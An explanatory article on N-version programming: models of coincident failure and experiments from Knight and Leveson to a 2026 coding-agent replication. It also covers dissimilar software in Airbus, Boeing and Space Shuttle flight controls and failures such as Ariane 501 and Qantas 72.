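For example, suppose the coordinator's explanation of how to handle a certain input is misleading in one project out of ten. A team that receives a misleading explanation fails on that input half the time, and a team that receives a good one never fails. Each team's overall chance of failing on the input is therefore 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. If a separate coordinator independently advised each team, the probability that both teams fail would be 0.05², or 0.0025. If both teams receive the same explanation, the probability is 0.1 × 0.5², or 0.025, which is ten times higher.

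If the coordinator stopped answering questions, each version might become less reliable. Salako and Strigini proved that replacing a common influence with two separate ones of the same kind never lowers the pair's expected reliability, provided the teams otherwise work in the same way. A manager could apply this by giving each team its own randomly generated test cases instead of testing both versions on one set. Omitting the tests would also remove the common influence, but it would leave more faults in both programs.

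### Averages and particular pairs

Both models describe the average over all the programs that a process might produce. A project gets one particular pair, which may be much better or worse than that average. In the four-program example, the average probability that both programs in a pair fail is 0.0037. Two separate draws produce Program 4 and one of the others 42 per cent of the time, and those two programs never fail together. But 36 per cent of the time both draws come from Programs 2 and 3, which fail on exactly the same inputs, so the pair fails with probability 0.0085. That is worse than the 0.0058 of an average single program.

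Eckhardt and Lee made the same point by noting that two heads in two tosses do not show that a coin is biased. Likewise, a pair of versions that never fail together is not evidence against the model. In *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, Popov and Strigini (1998) therefore turned to predicting the reliability of a specific pair.

Averages can also understate what diversity achieves. A safety assessor usually cares more about being confident that a particular system is good enough than about how good such systems are on average. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which adding a second version only halves the average failure probability, from 0.001 to 0.0005. With one version, the assessor can be 99 per cent sure that the system's failure probability is no higher than 0.01. With two, that limit falls to 0.001, because the second version protects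 against an unusually bad first one.

Putting real numbers into the formulas is harder, because estimating θ for a single input requires running many separately written programs on it, and a project may have only two. Large collections of programs make such estimates possible, and Almeida and colleagues have used both models to analyse programs written by people and by language models. For an ordinary project, Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the degree of dependence between versions has to be measured rather than assumed.

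The models also treat the programs as finished. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the models to versions that improve through debugging. It examines a trade-off in which removing faults makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

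## Did later experiments overturn the result?

Later experiments did not restore the assumption that separately written versions fail independently, but they showed that the amount of shared failure varies widely. In one set of programs, voting made the system about 460 times as reliable as a single version, which is close to what independence would give. In another, under some conditions, voting only halved the failure rate. Some of this variation comes from how the teams wrote and tested their programs, as Knight and Leveson's critics had argued from the start.

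### The dispute with UCLA

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis and three of his former students at UCLA, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that their own experiments had turned out differently, and that Knight and Leveson had studied classroom programming without the discipline that N-version programming requires. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that only a controlled experiment, with the same problem programmed under different processes, could show this, and that nobody had done one.

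The critics relied mainly on a 1987 UCLA study in which six two-person teams wrote flight control software in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, including only one identical pair. Tests after acceptance uncovered five more faults, again including one identical pair, and code inspection found another six, all different. Avizienis and Lyu concluded that identical faults were rare and that the results of the two experiments conflicted.

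Knight and Leveson answered that a count of identical faults does not measure coincident failures. The UCLA papers gave no failure rates, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that anyone had tested the six programs for independence. They also noted that two of the five faults found after acceptance were identical, compared with two of the 82 found before, though such small numbers prove little. Bishop attributes the shared faults to slips in procedure, including some illegible text and a failure to respond to a change in the specification.

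In an earlier UCLA experiment, Kelly did measure failure rates. He collected 18 programs, written from three different specifications, and ran them on 100 inputs. A single program failed on 27 per cent of the inputs and a three-version unit on 20 per cent. Knight and Leveson conceded that the comparison with their own programs might be unfair, since Kelly had not chosen his inputs at random and may have picked difficult ones. The small gain is also weak evidence of dependence, because the voting formula predicts that a unit of three versions, each failing 27 per cent of the time, will fail 18 per cent of the time even if their failures are independent.

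The complaint about student programmers also applied to the UCLA experiment, although its students were paid and worked full-time for twelve weeks in the summer. Knight and Leveson could not see why pay or full-time work would stop people from making similar mistakes. The programs in their own experiment averaged 1.6 faults each after development, compared with 1.8 at UCLA. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams of experienced professionals in England, Norway and Finland wrote reactor protection programs. Bishop reports that testing the programs against each other revealed no design faults. But omissions and ambiguities in the requirements document led to five faults that affected one version each and two that affected two versions.

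Avizienis and Lyu also objected to the scale of the 1986 experiment. Its specification was 6 pages long and its programs averaged 554 lines, while the specification for their own experiment at UCLA was 64 pages long and the programs were at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson considered both problems small, since software engineers call a program medium-sized at 50,000 lines or more. They said the UCLA specification was long because it dictated much of the design, including the exact algorithms for basic operations. It also fixed the intermediate results that the versions had to compare. A version that failed could recover by copying its internal state from the others, so all six had to store the same variables. Although a detailed specification leaves less room for misunderstanding, Knight and Leveson thought this one made the designs practically identical, so checking the programs against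 each other would naturally turn up few identical faults.

Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed, but pointed out that the students had already tested their programs and that the 200 cases only checked that each program was fit for the experiment. Kelly claimed that related faults appear in versions that have not gone through systematic testing. Knight and Leveson responded by citing a 1988 study by Shimeall and Leveson, which compared testing with voting on eight versions of a program and found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused the correlated failures. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense because people who design tests are likely to make the same mistakes as people who write programs.

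A German experiment with three reactor protection programs supports the same conclusion. According to Bishop, 12 of the 104 faults in these programs came from the specification, and 10 of those 12 remained after acceptance testing. Of the other 92 faults, only 8 remained. Testing removed most of the faults, but a much larger proportion of those left were specification faults, which several teams could share.

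### The NASA experiment

Avizienis had objected to calling Knight and Leveson's work an "experiment", because the word implies that others can repeat the procedure. A NASA-sponsored team that included Kelly then collected the same kind of data on a different problem, and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. In 1985, twenty pairs of graduate students from four universities spent ten weeks writing versions of a program that estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors. The program has to detect failed sensors and ignore them. After two rounds of tests, the team ran the finished versions on about 921,000 simulated inputs.

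Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, a 30-fold improvement. Bishop reports an estimate of only a fourfold improvement. Any single figure depends heavily on how one weights the conditions under which the programs ran. Littlewood and colleagues list the results for six of these conditions. The last column of the table shows the improvement that the voting formula predicts for three equally reliable versions that fail independently.

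| Sensors already failed | Another fails during the run | Failures per million, one version | Failures per million, three versions | Improvement | Improvement predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 73 | 17 | 4 times | about 4,600 times |
| 0 | yes | 472 | 140 | 3 times | about 700 times |
| 1 | no | 38 | 18 | 2 times | about 8,800 times |
| 1 | yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times | about 52 times |
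| 2 | no | 83 | 17 | 5 times | about 4,000 times |
| 2 | yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times | about 12 times |

Voting helped about as much as the formula predicts where single versions failed most often, but far less where they were reliable. The same twenty programs could therefore appear almost independent or almost completely dependent, depending on what was happening to the sensors. The two close matches do not prove independence, because the versions were not equally reliable, and for unequal versions independence would predict a larger gain.

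Bishop attributes most of the shared failures to nearly identical faults, which arose because programmers misunderstood the specification or the problem. But two quite different faults in the part of the program that decides which sensors to trust also caused many coincident failures. One version might trust too many sensors and another too few, but either mistake is most likely to matter when a sensor's status changes, so the two versions tend to fail at the same time.

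One possible objection to the launch interceptor problem was that its many logical ORs hide errors and so make failures coincide. The NASA problem is mostly arithmetic, where errors have little chance of being hidden this way, but its versions still failed together.

Combinations of versions varied widely in how well they reduced failures, as they had in 1986. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the possible three-version units masked every failure, depending on the operating conditions. About 10 per cent reduced the failure rate by a fifth or less.

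### The same problem with a cleaner process

In 1993, Lyu and He published the results of a more disciplined experiment, in which teams wrote flight control programs in a project with the company Rockwell. The teams started from a better specification, and each asked an average of 11 questions about it, compared with 150 in the NASA project. Bishop reports that 7 of the 12 versions were free of known faults after a first acceptance test, and 11 after a second. No fault that came from the specification survived acceptance testing. After the first test, an average unit of three versions was about 13 times as reliable as a single version, or 58 times if the voting system could also repair the versions it had outvoted.

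This was a different problem, so the comparison with NASA is loose. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reports an experiment closer to the one that Knight and Leveson had asked for. In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote programs in C for the NASA problem. They received a corrected specification, so they did not have to cope with a stream of revisions. Each program had to pass about 1,200 acceptance tests before the experimenters ran it on 100,000 random inputs.

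Thirty of the 34 versions never failed. The other four failed 2,760, 1,351, 618 and 2 times. Two versions failed together on only 57 inputs, and three never failed together. The NASA versions had produced about 2,300 coincident failures per 100,000 inputs.

The Hong Kong teams repeated some of the NASA teams' mistakes. During development, 4 of the 34 teams forgot to cut sensor readings down to 12 bits, as had 11 of the 20 NASA teams. Thirteen teams made the same mistake in setting the display mode. In all, five kinds of shared fault appeared in both projects, 17 years apart and on different continents, but the acceptance tests in Hong Kong caught them. This need not contradict Shimeall and Leveson, because the experimenters used the tests with which NASA had certified its own versions, and those tests had already exposed the same mistakes. A new project would not have such a test set. The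 faults that survived were all in the part of the program that detects failed sensors, which had also caused trouble in the NASA versions.

Cai and colleagues did not report a test of independence, but their failure counts allow a rough one. If the four faulty versions had failed independently, about 63 inputs would have caused a coincident failure, so the observed total of 57 shows no excess. The individual pairs look different:

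| Pair of versions | Inputs on which both failed | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 25 | about 8 |
| 29 and 34 | 32 | about 37 |
| 22 and 29 | 0 | about 17 |

Versions 22 and 34 failed together three times as often as expected by chance, while versions 22 and 29 never failed together. Most of the failures of versions 22 and 34 occurred when a sensor broke down during the run, whereas version 29 failed only in exceptional conditions outside the six in the NASA table. If the failures of versions 22 and 34 were independent within each operating condition, the expected number of joint failures across all conditions would be about 24, very close to the 25 observed. The excess comes from differences in difficulty between conditions, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and there is little sign of any further connection within each condition.

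Cai and colleagues claimed that three versions voting together were 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one, but a miscount inflates this range. They divided the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 three-version units that 34 versions can form. But each pair of versions belongs to 32 of those units, and all 32 fail when both versions in the pair fail. With this correction, the average unit fails on 0.3 inputs in 100,000 and the average single version on 139, an improvement of about 460 times. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 410 times.

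Cai and colleagues also wrote that their single versions were 50 times as reliable as NASA's, using a NASA failure rate of 0.069. With Knight and Leveson's figure of 0.006, the difference is about fourfold. Cai and colleagues credited the improvement to the stable specification, better training and a more controlled procedure. These reasons are plausible, but the projects also differed in programming language and team size, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

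### Thousands of contest programs

These experiments used a few dozen versions at most. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) examined 36,123 programs from the UVa Online Judge, a website where anyone can submit solutions to programming problems. The programs were written to solve the "3n+1" problem. Starting from a whole number, one halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until the result is 1. Each program receives two numbers and must find the longest sequence that starts from any number between them.

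van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, his doctoral thesis, describes the method. He ran every program on thousands of inputs, recorded where each one failed and calculated how often two randomly chosen programs would both fail. There was no majority vote, because he studied 1-out-of-2 systems. To simulate better programmers, he removed the least reliable programs step by step and repeated the calculation. Littlewood and colleagues had done the same with the 27 launch interceptor programs, but his much larger collection made the resulting trend far less dependent on a few programs.

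When the programs in the pool were unreliable, pairs failed together about as often as they would if their failures were independent. As the programs became more reliable, the joint failure rate exceeded the rate expected under independence by a growing factor, but for reliable programs a second version still reduced the failure probability about a hundredfold. Almeida and colleagues later repeated the analysis on 15,295 human-written programs for the same problem. When the average program failed on one input in ten thousand, a pair was 168 times as reliable as a single program, compared with 10,000 times if failures had been independent.

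The NASA results in the table above follow the same pattern, which fits Knight and Leveson's suggestion that debugging leaves behind the mistakes many programmers share. Among 8,069 incorrect first attempts at the 3n+1 problem, van der Meulen found 1,012 patterns of failure, but only a few were common, and a handful of faults largely determined which inputs were difficult.

These programs are better evidence about programmers' habits than about industrial software. They averaged about 37 lines, and most of the programmers were probably university students. Nobody supervised their work or kept them apart. They learned little more from the website than whether their answer was right, and they could keep submitting until it was.

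### Three versions or one good one?

Les Hatton, who also worked with Knight and Leveson's data, argued in 1997 that developing several versions can still be the better use of a budget even when their failures are dependent. As Littlewood and colleagues summarise his argument, three voting versions of ordinary quality will be more reliable than a single state-of-the-art version that takes the same effort. He added that the advantage grows as the required reliability rises.

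In Knight and Leveson's data, voting made the average system 19 times as reliable as a single version. By this argument, if three versions cost three times as much as one, voting is the better purchase unless tripling the budget for a single version would make that version more than 19 times as reliable.

There are good reasons to doubt that extra money would achieve this. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues explain that testing tends to first find the faults that cause frequent failures. Later faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability by less. Demonstrating an improvement is also expensive, because the number of failure-free tests required rises in proportion to the improvement. On these assumptions, Hatton's argument holds for the launch interceptor programs.

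It does not hold in general, because voting does not always make a system 19 times as reliable. In the four NASA conditions where single versions were reliable, three versions were only two to five times as reliable as one. Spending three times as much on a single version might well improve it by that much. In a commercial-standard project with professional programmers, a two-version system masked about 70 per cent of the failures of its main version, making it a little over three times as reliable for perhaps twice the cost.

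Hatton's claim that the advantage grows with reliability is also poorly supported. Littlewood and colleagues found that as versions improved, the gain from voting mostly rose in Knight and Leveson's data but tended to fall in NASA's, though they acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Their modelling suggested that the gain could rise or fall, and that a manager could hardly predict which. Lui Sha concluded the opposite, that one well-funded version is almost always better, but this is also hard to predict because it depends on how much reliability the extra money buys in a particular project.

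Bishop approaches the choice through the chance that a program contains no faults at all. If each version is fault-free with probability p, the chance that at least two of three are fault-free, so that they can outvote the third, is

p²(3 − 2p).

The formula pessimistically assumes that two faulty versions will always fail together. If p is 0.5, the three-version system has the same chance of being safe from faults as a single version. Six of Knight and Leveson's 27 versions never failed, which gives a p of 0.22. At that level, the single version has the better chance, at 22 per cent against about 13 per cent for three versions. If p is 0.9, the chance for three versions is 97 per cent. To do better by spending the whole budget on one version, a manager would have to raise its chance of being fault-free from 90 per cent to more than 97. Bishop concludes that diversity inspires the most confidence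 when the individual versions are already unlikely to contain faults.

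## How do flight control computers use dissimilar versions, and when has that failed?

Aircraft designers rarely use the textbook form of N-version programming, three separately written programs and a majority vote. Airbus puts two different programs in each flight control computer and disconnects the computer if they disagree. Boeing's 777 compares three results at every stage, but the differences are mostly in the processors and compilers. The Space Shuttle had four computers running one program and a fifth running another, which the crew could switch to by hand. Redundancy has still failed to help on several flights because the channels shared a program, an algorithm or a monitoring rule.

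In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move the elevators, ailerons, rudder and other control surfaces. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006) explains that such a system must never send wrong commands and must also remain available. These aims conflict because switching off a computer that may be faulty prevents wrong commands but leaves fewer computers to fly the aircraft.

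### Airbus: pairs of programs that disconnect

The Airbus A310 of the early 1980s used digital computers to control its slats, flaps and spoilers. The crew can cope if these surfaces stop responding, but a surface that moves on its own could bring the aircraft down. According to Knight and Leveson, the slat and flap system ran two programs on different microprocessors and continuously compared their outputs. If the outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a preset delay, without having to work out which program was right.

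The A320, certified in 1988, controls all its surfaces electrically, so losing the whole system would be far more serious. Its designers again used two programs that check each other, and installed five computers built this way. The computers are of two types, which Briere, Favre and Traverse describe in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (2001).

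| | Elevator and aileron computers | Spoiler and elevator computers |
|---|---|---|
| Number per aircraft | 2 | 3 |
| Manufacturer | Thomson-CSF | SFENA and Aerospatiale |
| Microprocessor | 68010 | 80186 |
| Programs in each computer | command and monitor | command and monitor, both different from those in the other type |
| Functions | full control laws, including protection against stalling | simpler control laws |

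Each computer has a command channel and a monitor channel, with separate processors, memories and power supplies. The command channel calculates where a control surface should be and drives its actuator. The monitor channel does its own calculation and compares the result with the command channel's output and with the surface's actual position. If the difference stays above a threshold for long enough, relays cut the computer off from the rest of the aircraft. Another computer, already running in standby, takes over almost at once.

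On the larger A340-600, pitch control passes from one primary computer to another, which uses different actuators, and then to the secondary computers. One working computer is enough to control the aircraft. Three would meet the safety objectives for pitch control, but Airbus fitted a fourth so that the aircraft could take off with one out of order.

This design has no majority vote, and the two programs in a computer need not agree exactly. Bishop explains that small differences are easier to allow in flight control than in, say, railway signalling. If two trains approach a junction, stopping either one may be equally correct, but all the programs must choose the same train, so they need fixed points at which to settle on an answer. In flight control, the sensors feed the aircraft's response to each command back to all the programs, which keeps their calculations close together.

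The designers still have to choose the threshold. Briere and colleagues explain that it must be high enough to allow for inaccurate sensors and for channels that are slightly out of sync, but low enough that the aircraft can withstand any error too small to trigger a disconnection.

The A320 uses different command and monitor programs to make it less likely that one error will move a control surface undetected. It uses different types of computer to make it less likely that one error will shut down all five computers. It therefore has four programs, although Briere and colleagues acknowledge that one would be enough to perform the function.

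Airbus also varied the tools that produced the code. On the A340, a tool generated part of the primary computers' code from the specification, using one translator for the command channel and another for the monitor. Programmers wrote the secondary computers' code by hand. By the A340-600, tools generated much of the code for both types of computer, so Airbus used different tools for each.

Choosing different electronic parts has become harder because there are fewer suppliers. Traverse and colleagues report that two teams choosing components independently were increasingly likely to pick some of the same ones. Airbus now has the teams agree in advance to use different components. This is forced diversity, and it reverses the usual rule of N-version programming that teams should not communicate.

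The Airbus channels still have much in common. The command and monitor hardware in a computer has basically the same design. Huebener, Luckner and Weber (2024) note that in typical fly-by-wire systems, engineers develop the control laws from one set of requirements and implement them in dissimilar command and monitor lanes. Both lanes can therefore correctly implement a requirement that is itself wrong. The two types of Airbus computer have different functional specifications, which gives some protection against an error in one specification, but both types still depend on the same sensors and the same engineers' understanding of the aircraft.

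When computers or sensors fail, the system falls back to simpler control. In "direct law", a surface moves in proportion to the pilot's stick, without the calculations that normally prevent a stall or an excessive bank. Airbus gave the secondary computers simpler functions partly because simple programs are more robust. The programs therefore differ more than if two teams had coded one specification, because the secondary computers avoid some of the difficult calculations.

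The A320 also has mechanical controls for the rudder and horizontal stabiliser in case all the computers fail. The A380 and A400M have an electrical backup instead. Traverse (2004) states that Airbus does not count the backup in certification, so the main system has to meet its safety targets without it.

### Boeing: three processors and three compilers

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, which Boeing calls channels, each with three processors, or lanes. According to *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), four other units, mainly analogue, measure the positions of the pilot's controls and send them to the flight computers as digital data. All nine lanes then calculate the commands for the control surfaces. In each channel, one lane transmits the results, and the other two can declare it failed if its output is wrong.

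Each channel also compares its command with those from the other two and selects the middle value. If the three channels calculate elevator angles of 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees, all of them send 2.1 to the analogue units, which drive the actuators. A single wrong value can't get through, however large the error. But if two channels are wrong in the same direction, the middle value will be wrong too.

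The lanes within each channel use different processors. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) lists them as an Intel 80486, a Motorola 68040 and an AMD 29050, each of which needs its own compiler for the Ada programming language. Bartley calls the nine lanes "identical", which is true of their calculations but not their processors. The three channels are copies of each other, so comparing them protects mainly against hardware failures and bad data. An error introduced by a compiler or processor should show up as a disagreement between lanes within a channel.

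Boeing originally planned for separate teams to write the programs. While developing the 7J7, an earlier project that led to the 777's flight control system, it found that the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) gives another reason for abandoning the plan, in a passage quoted by Bernd on the pilots' forum PPRuNe. In Boeing's experience, most errors came from requirements that were wrong or misunderstood. Programmers can help find such errors by working closely with the engineers who write the requirements, but the rules of N-version programming keep them apart.

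This is a strong objection to isolating teams that all work from one specification. Separate teams protect against coding errors, but Boeing thought the isolation would make the more common requirements errors harder to find. The objection applies less to the Airbus secondary computers, which have their own specifications.

Accounts differ on how far Boeing carried out its decision. Ashmore and colleagues write that different teams developed each lane's software, all in Ada. In *Re*, a newsgroup post about Ada on the 777, Garlington (1996) wrote that a single source program went through three compilers. Garlington worked for Lockheed and was relying on memory, but his account fits Yeh's reasoning better. On either account, most of the dissimilarity comes from the processors and compilers, so a mistake in the shared requirements would affect all nine lanes.

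The 777 also falls back to simpler control. In "normal" mode, the flight computers provide every function. In "secondary" mode, they still calculate the commands but without features such as stall protection. In "direct" mode, the analogue units bypass the flight computers and move the surfaces according to the pilot's controls. This mode would still work if the flight computers' software had a fault, whichever team or compiler introduced it. If the electronics failed as well, the pilot could still move two spoiler panels and the horizontal stabiliser through mechanical links.

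### The Space Shuttle: four copies and a stranger

The Space Shuttle carried five IBM computers of the same model. During launch and landing, four ran identical copies of the primary software, which IBM had written. The fifth ran a backup program that Rockwell, the Shuttle's builder, had written separately.

The four primary computers synchronised hundreds of times a second and compared their results. Each also sent its own commands to the hydraulic actuators, where three working computers could physically overpower a faulty one. This form of majority voting protected only against hardware failures, because all four computers ran the same program.

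The backup was there to protect against software faults and took no part in the voting. It could fly the ascent and the return to Earth but lacked many of the primary system's other functions. It kept track of the flight by monitoring the data that the primary computers requested from the sensors, so that the commander or pilot could hand over control by pressing a button, which no crew ever had to do in flight. The two programs came from different companies and scheduled their work differently, but they ran on the same type of hardware, used the same sensors and had to meet NASA's requirements for the same vehicle.

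On 10 April 1981, about twenty minutes before the Shuttle's first scheduled lift-off, the backup computer failed to synchronise with the primary computers, and NASA postponed the flight for two days. The fault was in the primary software. When the first primary computer started up, it set its starting time by checking a queue of timed events that should have been empty. A change to a start-up routine meant that the queue could already contain an entry, and a later change to a delay raised the chance of this problem to about one in 67 at each start-up.

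As a result, some of the primary system's work ran one cycle out of step with the rest. The four primary computers still agreed with each other because they all used the same starting time. But the backup detected requests for data at unexpected times. Its designers had programmed it to ignore such data to protect it from a malfunctioning primary system, so it never synchronised. Restarting the computers solved the problem.

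The Shuttle already had dissimilar software, which did not prevent this fault. The fault came to light because the backup worked differently from the four copies of the primary software. But the backup also relied on the primary system's timing, so a fault in the primary software stopped the backup from working when the Shuttle might have needed it.

### What certification allows

American and European rules require any failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers calculate this probability for physical failures, such as a short circuit or a broken part. For design faults, including software faults, they rely on a qualitative assessment and a strict development process. Traverse and colleagues note that nothing clearly requires a system to tolerate design faults, unless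 the manufacturer wants to put less effort into that process.

The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C from the industry body RTCA, allows manufacturers to use "multiple-version dissimilar software". As Ashmore and colleagues summarise it, the standard states that any work completed before the versions diverge, such as a shared requirements document, can put the same error into all of them. It also states that the degree of dissimilarity, and so the protection it provides, is usually impossible to measure. Manufacturers therefore normally use dissimilar versions as protection on top of everything else the standard requires.

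Certification would be much easier if manufacturers could multiply the programs' failure probabilities. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit. But if one in a hundred of the first program's failures coincided with a failure of the second, the pair would fail once in 10 million hours, a hundred times too often. A manufacturer would have to show that far fewer failures coincide, and it has no accepted way to do so.

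The standard is equally cautious about predicting a single program's reliability from measurements such as its structure or the rate at which testers find defects. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". A manufacturer that wanted numerical credit for two versions would therefore have no dependable figure for the reliability of either version or for the overlap in their failures.

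Airbus accepts these limits. Briere and colleagues describe dissimilarity as an additional precaution and say that Airbus does not use it to reduce its effort on software quality. Early proponents of N-version programming had hoped for that reduction. Ashmore and colleagues found no specific claim, numerical or otherwise, about how effective software diversity is in the A320 or the 777.

Nuclear regulators take a similar view. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns in its guidance that versions written from the same requirements may not fail independently. A 1996 Canadian draft guide, quoted by the National Academies, required two diverse shutdown systems for each reactor. It warned that similar software functions could undermine their diversity and recommended adding other kinds of diversity.

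### Identical software on Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds after its engines ignited on 4 June 1996. Its two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's movement and orientation, had identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was a backup, ready to take over. The same numerical overflow shut down the backup and, a fraction of a second later, the active unit.

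The software came from Ariane 4. Its routine for aligning the unit before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when it no longer had any use. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The software shut the unit down after such an error because its designers had assumed that the cause would be a random hardware failure and that the other unit would still be working. The main computer then used diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles so far that the rocket broke up.

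Dissimilar software might have saved the rocket, since one working unit would have been enough. The original programmers protected some of the conversions in this routine but chose to leave this one unprotected to save processing time. Another team might have stored the number in a larger format or limited it to the maximum value.

But the inquiry board found that the specification for the units did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. A second team would have had no more reason than the first to expect such high values, and the shutdown rule would have applied to its program too. Stopping the routine at lift-off, or testing the units with the real trajectory, would have prevented the failure more reliably than a second program.

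### One algorithm on Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 suddenly pitched nose-down twice, injuring more than 100 people. Cousot (2009) reprints an early notice from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which identified random spikes in the data from one of the aircraft's three air data and inertial reference units as the likely origin of the problem. The crew regained control within seconds, and the aircraft lost at most 650 feet during the recovery.

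The aircraft had two other units that were working properly, so a single faulty one should not have mattered. The Bureau's full investigation traced the problem to how the flight control computers handled angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The primary computers normally used the average of two sensors, and checked each against the middle of all three values. If either differed too much, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds, then went back to the current readings. They could therefore use a false value if a second spike arrived at the end of that period. The computers then reacted as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed the nose down.

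All three primary computers used this algorithm, so passing control from one to another did not remove the fault. Having separate teams write the software would not have removed it either if their specification had required the same 1.2-second rule. The teams would have needed freedom to choose a different method. The 777, for example, takes the middle value of its three radio altimeters, so a spike from only one of them has no effect. A similar method for angle of attack would have filtered out the spikes on Qantas 72.

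The Airbus secondary computers could not have made this mistake in direct law, which does not use angle of attack to push the nose down. But they take over only when the primary computers drop out, so this dissimilar backup is of little use when a primary computer stays in control and sends a harmful command that the system does not detect as wrong.

### Three computers lost on China Airlines 202

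On 14 June 2020, China Airlines flight 202, an Airbus A330 from Shanghai, lost all three primary flight control computers almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei. This disabled its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. Ashmore and colleagues report that the pilots braked hard manually and stopped the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

Taiwan's investigators found that a false alarm had caused the computers to disconnect. The pilot was moving the rudder pedals at touchdown, when the rudder controls switch from flight rules to ground rules. The command and monitor channels in each computer are not exactly synchronized, so they could read the pedals at slightly different moments and calculate different rudder commands. On this landing, the difference exceeded the threshold, and the first primary computer disconnected. The other two used the same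 monitoring rule in the same conditions and also disconnected.

Neither channel had to make a mistake for this to happen. Comparing two programs protects against wrong commands, but it also means that harmless differences can shut a computer down. All three computers used the same rule for deciding when a difference mattered, and all three faced the same landing conditions. Making the command and monitor programs more dissimilar would not have helped, and might have made such differences larger. If the designers had known to give the primary computers different monitoring rules, one of them might have kept running.

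The secondary computers kept working, and their dissimilar design preserved the pilots' basic flight controls. But the braking aids needed to slow the aircraft on the runway depended on the three identical primary computers, and the secondary computers could not provide them.

### Why a good service record does not show independence

By 2006, Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours, and Traverse and colleagues considered the service record satisfactory. They described two flights on which it had helped to have two types of computer. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and the computers overheated. The two elevator and aileron computers both stopped working because they contained a component that did not fully meet its temperature specification, and the spoiler and elevator computers took over. On an A340, an unusual failure of a single component temporarily disabled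 all three primary computers.

These flights show that dissimilar computers are useful, but both involved hardware, so they are not evidence that one computer's program will work when the other type's program fails. To learn that from experience, an engineer would need records of what one program did with the inputs that made the other fail. Knight and Leveson's experiment supplied such records, but airlines have no equivalent, and very reliable aircraft have few software failures to study.

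Suppose the software in each type of computer fails once in 10 million hours. If the failures are independent, both types will fail in the same hour once in 100 trillion hours. If one in a hundred failures of one type coincides with a failure of the other, joint failures will happen once in a billion hours, 100,000 times as often. Even then, there would be a 96 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure in 40 million hours, so we could not tell from a perfect record over that period which case was true.

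Forty million hours is also too short to confirm the safety target directly. *Design for Validation* considers a limit of one failure in a billion for a ten-hour flight and concludes that testing a system from the outside clearly cannot demonstrate it. Under the calculation Littlewood and colleagues used for single programs, 99 per cent confidence in a limit of one failure per billion hours would require about 4.6 billion failure-free hours. Forty million failure-free hours would support a limit of only about one failure per 9 million hours. Even this is generous, because the Airbus total combines several aircraft models with different computers and programs.

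The software on China Airlines 202 had been through more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other failure of this kind. A fault that appears only with a rare combination of timing and pilot input can stay hidden for years.

Some failures also go unnoticed. Ashmore and colleagues describe a military aircraft that had been rigorously developed and thoroughly tested, with dozens already in service. During a weapons test, engineers fitted equipment that recorded much more data than usual. The data showed that every computer on board failed and restarted as the aircraft passed through the speed of sound. The aircraft had enough momentum and mechanical control to coast through the interruption, and the pilot had not noticed it.

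## What happened when coding agents repeated the experiment?

Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents instead of students and published the results in June 2026. Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance test, and 27 of them never failed in a million runs. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Nearly all the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Voting cut the average number of failures by two-thirds, mainly by outvoting one very unreliable program.

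### How the agents wrote the programs

Ron and colleagues paired five agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex, with models in 23 combinations. Each combination wrote the launch interceptor program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents worked from the same specification as the students, and each program again had to pass 200 test cases.

| Agent system | Attempts | Programs that passed |
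|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | 13 |
| Codex | 15 | 11 |
| Cursor | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini | 15 | 8 |
| OpenCode | 18 | 10 |

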